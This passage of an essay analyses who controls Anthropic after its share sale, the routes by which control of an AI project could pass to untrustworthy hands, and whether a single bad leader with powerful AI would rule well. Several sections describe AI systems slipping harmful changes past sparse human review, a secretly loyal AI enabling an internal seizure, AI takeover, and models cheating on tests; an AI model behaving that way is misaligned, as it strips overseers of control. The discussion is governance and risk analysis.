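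The founders decide by majority how to cast their share of the vote. If they cannot reach a majority, their share is divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. Four people can decide the general vote when all seven founders are in the group, but two could decide it if only three were left and no successor had joined.

Ben Mann co-leads Anthropic's experimental arm, and the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder, but he is outside this group and has no say over the special share. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, adds that the seven can confidentially name ranked successors. This should prevent a scramble if a founder dies suddenly, but outsiders cannot judge how trustworthy the next controllers are without knowing their identities.

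The Trust has five positions for trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. One was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, and each serves a one-year term that the Trust can renew without limit. Three trustees could therefore keep choosing others who agree with them, and together they could choose most of Anthropic's directors. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have made the Trust more loyal to the company's mission but less independent of the founders.

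Accounts differ on how much the Trust can do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that it can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Their main power is to choose directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive. This makes the Trust powerful when it has time to act, but not when the company must decide within a day whether to release a dangerous model.

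A vacancy can weaken even that power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the share sale. A Trust-elected director had resigned in May, and the Trust had not yet replaced him. This left six directors, three of them elected by the Trust, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break most ties. If the Trust's three directors had voted against the other three, Amodei's side would have won, although the charter gave the Trust the right to elect a majority.

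### The employee vote and the founders' departure

Anthropic gives its employees special shares that have votes but no financial value. On the cover of the filing, the company says only that these shares carry votes on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the employees would settle some disputes between the founders and the Trust, because the founders would need their support to overrule it.

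Employees may not be neutral judges, however. They work for the founders, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board. At Anthropic, employees lose their voting shares if they join a rival. This rule keeps competitors from influencing the vote, but it also takes the vote away from employees who leave in protest to work for a competitor. Employees who stay might still oppose a founder who ordered something outrageous, and an open vote would let them do so together.

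The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then decide the general vote, which would still elect only three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company at that point, since it would still elect the other four. He thinks the Trust looks good for governing a company but not designed for AI safety.

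KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, explains that the board would also then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. An outside buyer would probably need several elections to replace the directors it could vote on. Anthropic has also planned for the Trust's share ending up with someone who does not care about the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's rules on public benefit, but the new holder could choose directors who interpreted those rules very differently.

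### What the structure can resist

The structure protects Anthropic well against a hostile purchase of its shares. While the founders' share exists, someone who bought every ordinary share would still have less than half the general vote. After the founders' share expires, that buyer could elect three directors, but not a majority. Amazon and Google could sell their stock to a buyer who would gain votes with it, but those votes would not control the Trust's four seats.

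The Trust protects much less against the founders themselves. It would have to notice that they were abusing the company's AI, find directors willing to act, and rely on the staff to accept a new chief executive. OpenAI's board failed at this last step. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, also sits on the board committee that receives advance notice when the trustees plan to appoint a new trustee. This gives the founders time to object to an appointment, but not a veto over it.

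The charter cannot stop a government from blocking a model, as the June order showed, and it can do little about theft or a seizure of the company's computers. The version examined by loops required Anthropic to tell the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. This helps when executives plan an ordinary sale, since the trustees can try to prevent it through the directors, but the Trust would get no such notice of a theft.

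### Changes that no share register records

A small group inside a project might seize control without changing the project's formal governance. If the group controlled the model's weights, the computers that run them and the monitoring software, it could use the AI for its own ends while the board continued to meet. This would be easier if the AI were secretly loyal to the group. Outsiders might trust the project for months after the people they trusted had lost control of it, because no court filing or election would mark the change.

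If a thief steals the leader's model, the leader still has it and may be as trustworthy as before, but the thief now controls a copy. How much the thief can do depends on computing power as well as the model. A gang with a hundredth of the leader's computing power can run only about a hundredth as many copies, while a large state might soon use the stolen model to build a better one.

Delegating work to AI can shift control of a project away from people without anyone planning it. Suppose that AI systems propose many changes to a project each week, and people have time to check only one in ten closely. When they check a harmful change, they notice the harm half the time. They therefore have a 5% chance of catching any particular harmful change. If the AI proposes twenty harmful changes, there is a 36% chance that nobody catches any of them. If people checked every proposal this closely, the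 chance of missing all twenty would be about one in a million.

Each harmful change might look sensible. One could let an agent approve another agent's work, and another could shorten how long the project keeps its records. The executives would still have the right to overrule the AI, but after a few years they might not understand the project well enough to do so. Early on, they could go back to checking more of the work by hand, but later they might have no employees left who knew how.

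If the AI is obedient, this delegation gives the executives power over employees. If it is misaligned, the AI gains control, and the executives may not realize they have lost it.

### How long trust has to last

Control of a leading AI project could pass to someone or something untrustworthy through succession, pressure from investors, a merger, government action, an internal seizure, theft or delegation to AI. Suppose each of these seven routes has an independent 0.7% chance of causing this each year. Each risk looks small on its own, but the combined chance is about 4.8% a year. If the yearly chance is 5% and nobody can reverse the change, the chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Keeping the ten-year risk at 10% would require a combined yearly risk of about 1%.

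These figures are illustrative, and recent history is too short to show whether 5% is too high. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together account for about nine company-years since November 2023. Even if none of them came under untrustworthy control in that time, which some critics would dispute, a 5% yearly risk would still leave a 63% chance of seeing no such change.

The risk may also rise over time, because more people will try to control a project as its AI becomes more powerful. If the yearly risk is 1% for eight years and 15% for the next two, the ten-year risk is about 33%, and most of it comes in the last two years. Eight years without incident would then be poor evidence that the ninth will also pass without one.

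The ability to recover from an untrustworthy controller makes a large difference. A court may reverse an illegal takeover, voters may remove a president, and directors may dismiss a corrupt executive. The table starts with a trustworthy leader and keeps the yearly risk at 5%, so every row has a 40% chance of at least one period under an untrustworthy controller.

| After an untrustworthy controller takes over | Chance that one is in control after ten years |
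|---|---|
| Nobody can ever remove it | 40% |
| A 5% chance of recovery each year | 33% |
| A 25% chance of recovery each year | 16% |
| A 25% chance of recovery in the first year, and none after that | 32% |

The last row represents lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes practically impossible to reverse. A usurper might need a year to replace the generals and retrain the AI, after which nobody could undo the takeover. Others have a fair chance of removing the usurper in that first year, but the result after ten years is still nearly as bad as if recovery had been almost hopeless throughout.

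If lock-in comes at a date that nobody chooses, the long-run outcome depends only on who has control on that date. With a 25% chance of recovery each year, the probability that an untrustworthy controller is in charge is 8.5% after two years and 16% after ten. But controllers can influence the date. A trustworthy leader may put off permanent decisions because they might be wrong, while a usurper will want to make those decisions before anyone can remove them from power. Untrustworthy leaders are therefore more likely to lock in their rule.

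A trustworthy leader could try to end the danger early by giving up some of its power. Suppose it takes two years to spread control among institutions that no later leader could recapture. With no chance of recovery, the risk of losing control during those two years is just under 10%, compared with 40% over ten years. But mistakes in the new institutions would be hard to correct, and people would be designing them before they had much experience with very powerful AI.

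### Claims that need trust to last

The claim that a single leader will not abuse its power depends on the leader being trustworthy for as long as the power lasts. A leader might sincerely promise to use its AI well for thirty years, but that promise would not bind the people who replaced it. If the risk of losing control to someone untrustworthy is 5% each year, the chance of this happening within thirty years is 79%.

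Some uses of a lead need much less time. If a leader plans to pause for six months and publish what it learns about alignment, the chance that someone untrustworthy will take control during the pause is only about 2.5%. Other developers would still have the published research if control changed later. It is therefore safer to rely on a trustworthy leader for a short task with lasting benefits than for decades of good government.

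A lead can still relieve a project of the pressure to race after control of the project changes. If the project is two years ahead when a new controller takes over, it is still two years ahead afterward, because the takeover doesn't speed up its rivals. So the new controller has the same time to spend on safety.

A new controller may waste the project's lead. If many researchers leave in protest and the project advances at half the speed of its rivals, it loses six months of its lead each year, so a two-year lead is gone after four years. A usurper who expects a countercoup may also rush, like the ruler in Gan's model who had no rivals but feared losing power. Of the ways control can change, only theft of the AI model can end the relief from competitive pressure even if the original leader stays in charge and behaves perfectly, because a rival would then have the same model.

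## Whether any version of the case survives a bad leader

A long lead relieves a bad leader of the pressure to race, just as it would a good one. How much others gain from that depends on what makes the leader bad.

### Five kinds of bad leader

A careless leader means well but ignores warnings or runs a sloppy project. A selfish leader wants wealth, safety and a long life, and cares little or not at all about other people's welfare. A domineering leader wants people to submit to him, even if he gets nothing else out of it. A fanatical leader wants to remake the world to fit a belief that he refuses to question, and a cruel leader enjoys other people's pain. A leader can fit more than one of these descriptions. Stalin led a fanatical movement, and he also gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims.

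*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes several of these failings using the "Dark Tetrad" of personality traits: Machiavellianism (a habit of manipulating people for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (a lack of empathy and guilt, often with impulsive behavior) and sadism (pleasure in hurting others). Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they have very high levels of at least some of these traits. They suspect that malevolent people are more common among business, military and political leaders than elsewhere, perhaps because malevolent people want power more than most people do.

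A malevolent leader could also make an AI project less safe. People high in psychopathy tend to take extreme risks, so Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent leaders to ignore more warning signs and skip more precautions, which would make misaligned AI more likely. They think the evidence is fairly weak on how such leaders affect the wider world.

Some malevolent people are very disciplined, however. A widely used psychopathy checklist scores cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt separately from impulsiveness and sudden anger. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people probably score high on the cruel traits and low on the impulsive ones. Such a person could run a careful AI project. He could also hide his character for years, because psychologists mostly diagnose people whose behavior has already put them in prison or treatment.

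*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as absolutely certain of their beliefs, convinced that humanity consists of a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willing to use any means, including violence. Such certainty often leads to bad decisions. Nazi Germany's nuclear program failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". But fanatical regimes can put their beliefs aside when they need results, as the Soviet Union did when it built nuclear weapons, so a fanatical leader might still align his AI.

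Some fanatics also lack the self-interest that makes other leaders careful. A leader who welcomes the end of the world has no reason to fear an AI that might cause it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity.

All five kinds of leader could have the same lead, but they would probably use it differently.

| Leader | Avoids misaligned AI | Keeps dangerous AI from attackers | Uses power well |
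|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Often fails to | Tries, but may let a thief or a disguised request through | Possibly, if no mistake is too serious |
| Selfish | If healthy, secure and patient | When an attack would hurt the leader | Only where generosity is nearly free |
| Domineering | Usually, unless ambition makes him hurry | Yes, because armed subjects could resist him | No |
| Fanatical | If he puts his beliefs aside in the laboratory | Yes, except from fellow believers | Only by the standards of his own belief |
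| Cruel | If he is disciplined | When an attack would hurt the leader | No |

### The argument that secure power improves rulers

Some people think that even a fairly bad ruler would eventually use AI well. In 2026, Seth Herd, whose fears about the spread of self-improving AI came up earlier, debated this with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. They exchanged and revised private drafts for about a month, then published the results while still disagreeing. They were discussing one person, or a few, in command of an obedient superintelligence. Herd mostly considers a ruler whom nobody can threaten, which is closer to Bostrom's singleton than to a company with a two-year lead.

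Herd's argument starts from his view that the vast majority of people, even most of those psychologists would call sociopaths, feel more goodwill than ill will toward others.

Herd then argues that history gives a misleading picture of what power does to people. Most kings risked death or torture, for themselves and their families, if they lost the throne. Fear and competition made them worse. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear, so Herd expects him to behave better at once and, over decades, to become a better person.

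Generosity would also cost such a ruler almost nothing. Herd's example is imperial Russia, where nobles treated their serfs badly mainly because treating them well would have cost money. He admits that everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models, but the economic point doesn't depend on Russia. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, a ruler who gave away 1% of it would give people ten times what the world produces today.

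Honest advice would also prevent harm from incompetence and ignorance, which Herd thinks caused many of the deaths under dictators, especially in famines. In one Soviet case, a regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and met his target by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled production for years. A superintelligence that told the ruler the truth would have exposed the plan immediately.

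Finally, the ruler would have centuries to change his mind. Herd expects him to hear criticism, ask his AI whether his critics have a point, and gradually drop beliefs that don't make sense. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance that the person who gains control is truly horrible at 1–10%, but stresses that he is very unsure of both figures.

Among bad leaders, the argument that generosity costs a very rich ruler little works best for selfish ones. The ruler has to care about other people only slightly, because a tiny share of an enormous economy is still a great deal. A ruler who doesn't care about them at all may leave them with nothing, however rich he is. A domineering ruler is a different problem because he wants other people's obedience, and no amount of wealth can substitute for it.

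One reader raised the related objection that people who are already safe and comfortable still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might want to control his subjects' culture and opinions. Herd agreed that this was a real concern, but thought the easiest way for such a ruler to win admiration would be to give people what they want. That may be true of a ruler who wants to be liked, but it is less reassuring if he wants people to submit to him.

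### Leopold's two countries

In reply, cousin_it argues that people usually suffer more under rulers who have more power over them and answer to nobody. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well while his regime in the Congo committed atrocities. Since the same man ruled both, cousin_it attributes the difference to how much power he had over each population.

Leopold led both countries but had different power in each, so comparing them provides useful evidence that a leader's character is not enough to predict his behavior. But the countries also differed in other ways. Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, and Herd argues that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need to seize rubber from anyone.

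cousin_it expected this reply, and pointed out that the early United States did not need the labor of Native Americans either, and treated them terribly. Herd answers that Americans wanted their land. cousin_it then imagines a ruler so rich that he could easily spare some land and resources for his favorite creatures. Such a ruler might not choose existing people, with all their faults, when he could create new beings that pleased him more.

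cousin_it uses colonial India to show what happens when power spreads to the people it affects. Under British rule, India had regular famines that killed many millions, and cousin_it argues that independence ended them. This suggests that rulers who answer to hungry people are more likely to feed them. Herd could reply that food would cost a ruler with advanced AI almost nothing. But cousin_it also mentions today's homelessness, much of which rich societies could easily prevent, so lowering the cost of help may not be enough.

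cousin_it also doubts that rulers would accept honest advice. Rulers have always liked to surround themselves with people who agree with them, and the US government's dispute with Anthropic suggests that they will want AI that doesn't question their orders. A ruler whose AI flatters him may come to see himself as more important and everyone else as less real.

An AI's honest advice is a safeguard only if the ruler wants to hear it. Herd thinks a superintelligence would not flatter anyone by accident, because it would have to be very good at telling truth from fantasy. The ruler would have to ask for flattery, and would remember having asked. But Herd concedes that leaders tend to gather flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this may lead them to order their AI to flatter them.

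### Comfort and complacency

Another reader disputed the idea that safety makes people better, arguing that people often improve because something in their lives has gone wrong, and that a ruler who gets everything he wants may never feel the need to. The reader compared him to a three-year-old who is given anything he asks for and faces no difficulty unless he requests it, and who would probably not grow into the best version of himself.

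The ruler could ask his AI to make him wiser, but he might first ask for something that changed him for the worse and removed any desire to be wise. His AI's design would also influence him. An AI that often pointed out contradictions might lead him toward one philosophy, while another could make him happier by getting him interested in a religion.

Herd replied that the ruler's values would not have to change. If he already wished people well, he could tell the AI to make their lives better. This argument is more modest than the claim that secure power improves people, but it depends more on who the ruler is. A ruler with no goodwill would have to change before he gave that order, and the reader's objection is that he might never want to.

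Although the two debaters reach different conclusions, both would rather that nobody built superintelligence, or that developers built one that acted on good values instead of obeying a particular person. Herd favors control by one person only because he considers it less dangerous than giving many people AI that can invent new weapons and improve itself, although others dispute whether attackers would have the advantage. He says that without the danger of misalignment he would be undecided between concentrating power and spreading it.

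cousin_it's warning about several competing overlords gives some support to Herd's preference for one. Rulers who spend resources on ordinary people may lose to rivals who spend everything on competition. A sole ruler would not face that pressure and could afford to be generous, if he wanted to be.

### Leaders whom reflection may not change

Fanatics and malevolent people are the hardest cases for Herd's optimism. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* explains that they may be much more dangerous than selfish people, because they may not want to change and can value harm for its own sake. If a selfish ruler's factories cause suffering, other people might pay him to use a slightly more expensive method that causes much less. A ruler who wants the suffering would be much harder to bargain with.

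The essay also cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who sees no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after gaining wealth, power or a longer life. Karnofsky adds that some people would build AI to promote their religion rather than question it.

An honest AI might not help. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical theocratic ruler who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands and gains control of a superintelligence in 2040. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that served his deepest wishes might spare him that pain and reshape the world to match his beliefs.

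Herd doubts that people can hold grudges for centuries, and many fanatics do eventually change their minds. But a fanatic who believes his holy book or party is infallible may see changing his mind as a betrayal, and may therefore order his AI to prevent it.

Goodwill toward most people is also compatible with extreme cruelty toward a few. The same essay on fanaticism describes a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion. The researchers counted people who agreed that we should create hell if it did not exist, said the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

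People often answer strange hypothetical questions carelessly, many participants contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, and the samples were not representative. Most people who gave these answers would probably never act on them. But 1% of humanity is about 80 million people, so a ruler who was kind to the other 99% could still cause more suffering than any past tyrant.

The essay also attributes about 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical groups and regimes. This is consistent with Herd's view that greed and incompetence caused most suffering under dictators, because Herd includes famines that nobody intended and the figure for fanatics leaves them out. If Herd is right that AI would prevent most accidental harm, the remaining harm would mostly be intentional, and fanatics have caused a great deal of intentional harm.

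Herd thinks fewer than 1% of people are plainly malevolent, but that they are more common among the powerful. If 1% of people were malevolent, and they were ten times as likely as others to reach the top, about 9% of leaders would be malevolent, near the upper end of Herd's 1–10% range. Fanatics who are not otherwise malevolent would raise the share of dangerous leaders further.

### Takeover by a person or by an AI

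For someone who supports a single leader mainly to avoid misaligned AI, a bad human ruler is acceptable only if he would be better than the AI. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson (2025) tentatively leans toward thinking the human ruler would be worse.

In the essay, which Forethought also published, Davidson begins by comparing ordinary people with ordinary AI. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward only good behavior in AI. Developers can also watch AI much more closely than parents can watch a child. He found the AI models of early 2025 kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

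But if an AI seizes power against its developer's wishes, its training must have failed in some important way. Davidson thinks the failure might be limited, since an AI could reject human control and still have learned to care about people. An AI's values are also much harder to predict than a person's, so they could be very strange.

A person who seizes power is more likely than most people to be self-obsessed, manipulative or callous. People can also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. A person might make disastrous mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid, unless he followed its advice. But Davidson agrees with Herd that a ruler who already has everything has fewer practical reasons to mistreat people.

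Davidson acknowledges that his comparison has a weakness, because developers increasingly train AI on tasks where a program scores only the result, which may teach it to be productive more than kind. The later finding that all 20 models in Gray Swan's test cheated at least occasionally fits this worry, although cheating on a software task is weak evidence of how an AI would govern.

One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had already considered the question and concluded the opposite, that human takeover was probably better on average. Nobody has observed either kind of takeover, so both views rest mostly on guesses about character. Davidson compares AI takeover with human takeover, but a selfish leader might keep the lead for years without taking over the world. The comparison therefore matters most for leaders who would use their AI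 to rule everyone.

### What the leader's rule must be worth

A simple calculation can combine the risk of misalignment with the quality of the leader's rule. A misaligned outcome has a value of 0, and the best realistic future has a value of 1. The risk of misalignment is *a* with several developers and *b* with one. Without misalignment, a world with several developers is worth *S*, and a single leader's rule is worth *L*. Both *S* and *L* account for any harm from misuse or abuse of power.

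One leader is better only if (1 − *b*)*L* is greater than (1 − *a*)*S*. Suppose that having one leader cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, and that a world with several developers is worth 0.8. That world then has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. To beat it, the leader's rule must be worth more than 0.56/0.85, or about 0.66.

| Misalignment risk with several developers | Misalignment risk with one | What the leader's rule must be worth |
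|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | More than 0.76 |
| 30% | 30% | More than 0.80 |
| 30% | 15% | More than 0.66 |
| 80% | 40% | More than 0.27 |

People who think misalignment is very likely can therefore accept a much worse leader, which helps explain why Herd and his critics disagree. But a careless leader may not reduce the risk at all. If the risk is 30% with several developers and above 44% with a careless leader, having several developers is better even if the leader would rule perfectly after a successful launch.

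The value of a world with several developers also depends on who they are. If all of them were selfish and spent most of their resources fighting each other, that world might be worth only 0.3. If the risk of misalignment were 30% with several developers and 15% with a single leader, a selfish leader would then need to be worth only about 0.25 for the two options to be equally good.

Supporters usually don't know in advance what the leader will be like, so they have to average over the possibilities. Suppose that most leaders' rule would be worth 0.9, but that a few leaders would be horrible. Suppose also that misalignment is worth 0, and that its risk is 30% with several developers and 15% with a single leader. If several developers are worth 0.8 when misalignment is avoided, the average across possible leaders must be above 0.66 for a single leader to be the better choice.

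| Chance that the leader is horrible | One leader is better only if horrible rule is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | −23 |
| 5% | −3.9 |
| 10% | −1.5 |

A value of −1 means an outcome as bad as the best future is good. At the top of Herd's range, a single leader is therefore a bad bet if horrible rule would be more than 1.5 times as bad as the best future is good. At the bottom, the threshold is 23 times. Much of the disagreement between an optimist and a pessimist may come from how bad they think permanent rule by a sadist would be, and Herd's percentages alone are not enough to settle that.

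The usual argument for reducing the risk of misalignment reverses if the leader's rule would be worse than misalignment. Suppose misalignment is valued at 0 and a cruel leader's rule would be valued at −1. With a 60% risk of misalignment, the expected value is −0.40. If the leader's caution reduces the risk to 15%, the expected value falls to −0.85, because he is more likely to stay in control. Anything else that helps him succeed also makes the expected outcome worse, including the time that his lead gives him.

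This is a reason to keep cruel people away from the project, not to hope for misaligned AI. It also doesn't mean every bad ruler falls below 0. Where 0 lies depends on what a misaligned AI would do. Many tyrants would be better than an AI that killed everyone, but fewer would be better than one that left people alive and fairly well off, which Davidson thinks is possible.

### The narrowest version

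One version of the case for a single leader can hold even under some bad leaders. The risk of misalignment is probably lower with one developer than with several racing without rules, provided that the developer has a long and secure lead and its leader is competent, patient, secure in power and certain to lose a great deal if the AI escapes control.

A selfish or domineering leader can meet those conditions. So can a disciplined sadist, although the lower risk would not make the world better off under him. A careless leader cannot, nor can a fanatic who ignores evidence or welcomes disaster.

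This version doesn't cover how the leader will treat other people once the AI works. He may let an ally use it against exiled journalists, keep its benefits for himself or stay in power forever. He may also launch it at a level of risk that nobody else would accept. A less secure successor may rush.

A single leader can lower the risk of misalignment and still be worse overall. For example, the risk might be 30% with several developers and 15% with a single leader. If the outcome with several developers is worth 0.8 when misalignment is avoided, a single leader whose rule is worth 0.7 is better overall and one whose rule is worth 0.6 is worse, even if both leaders are equally careful with their AI.
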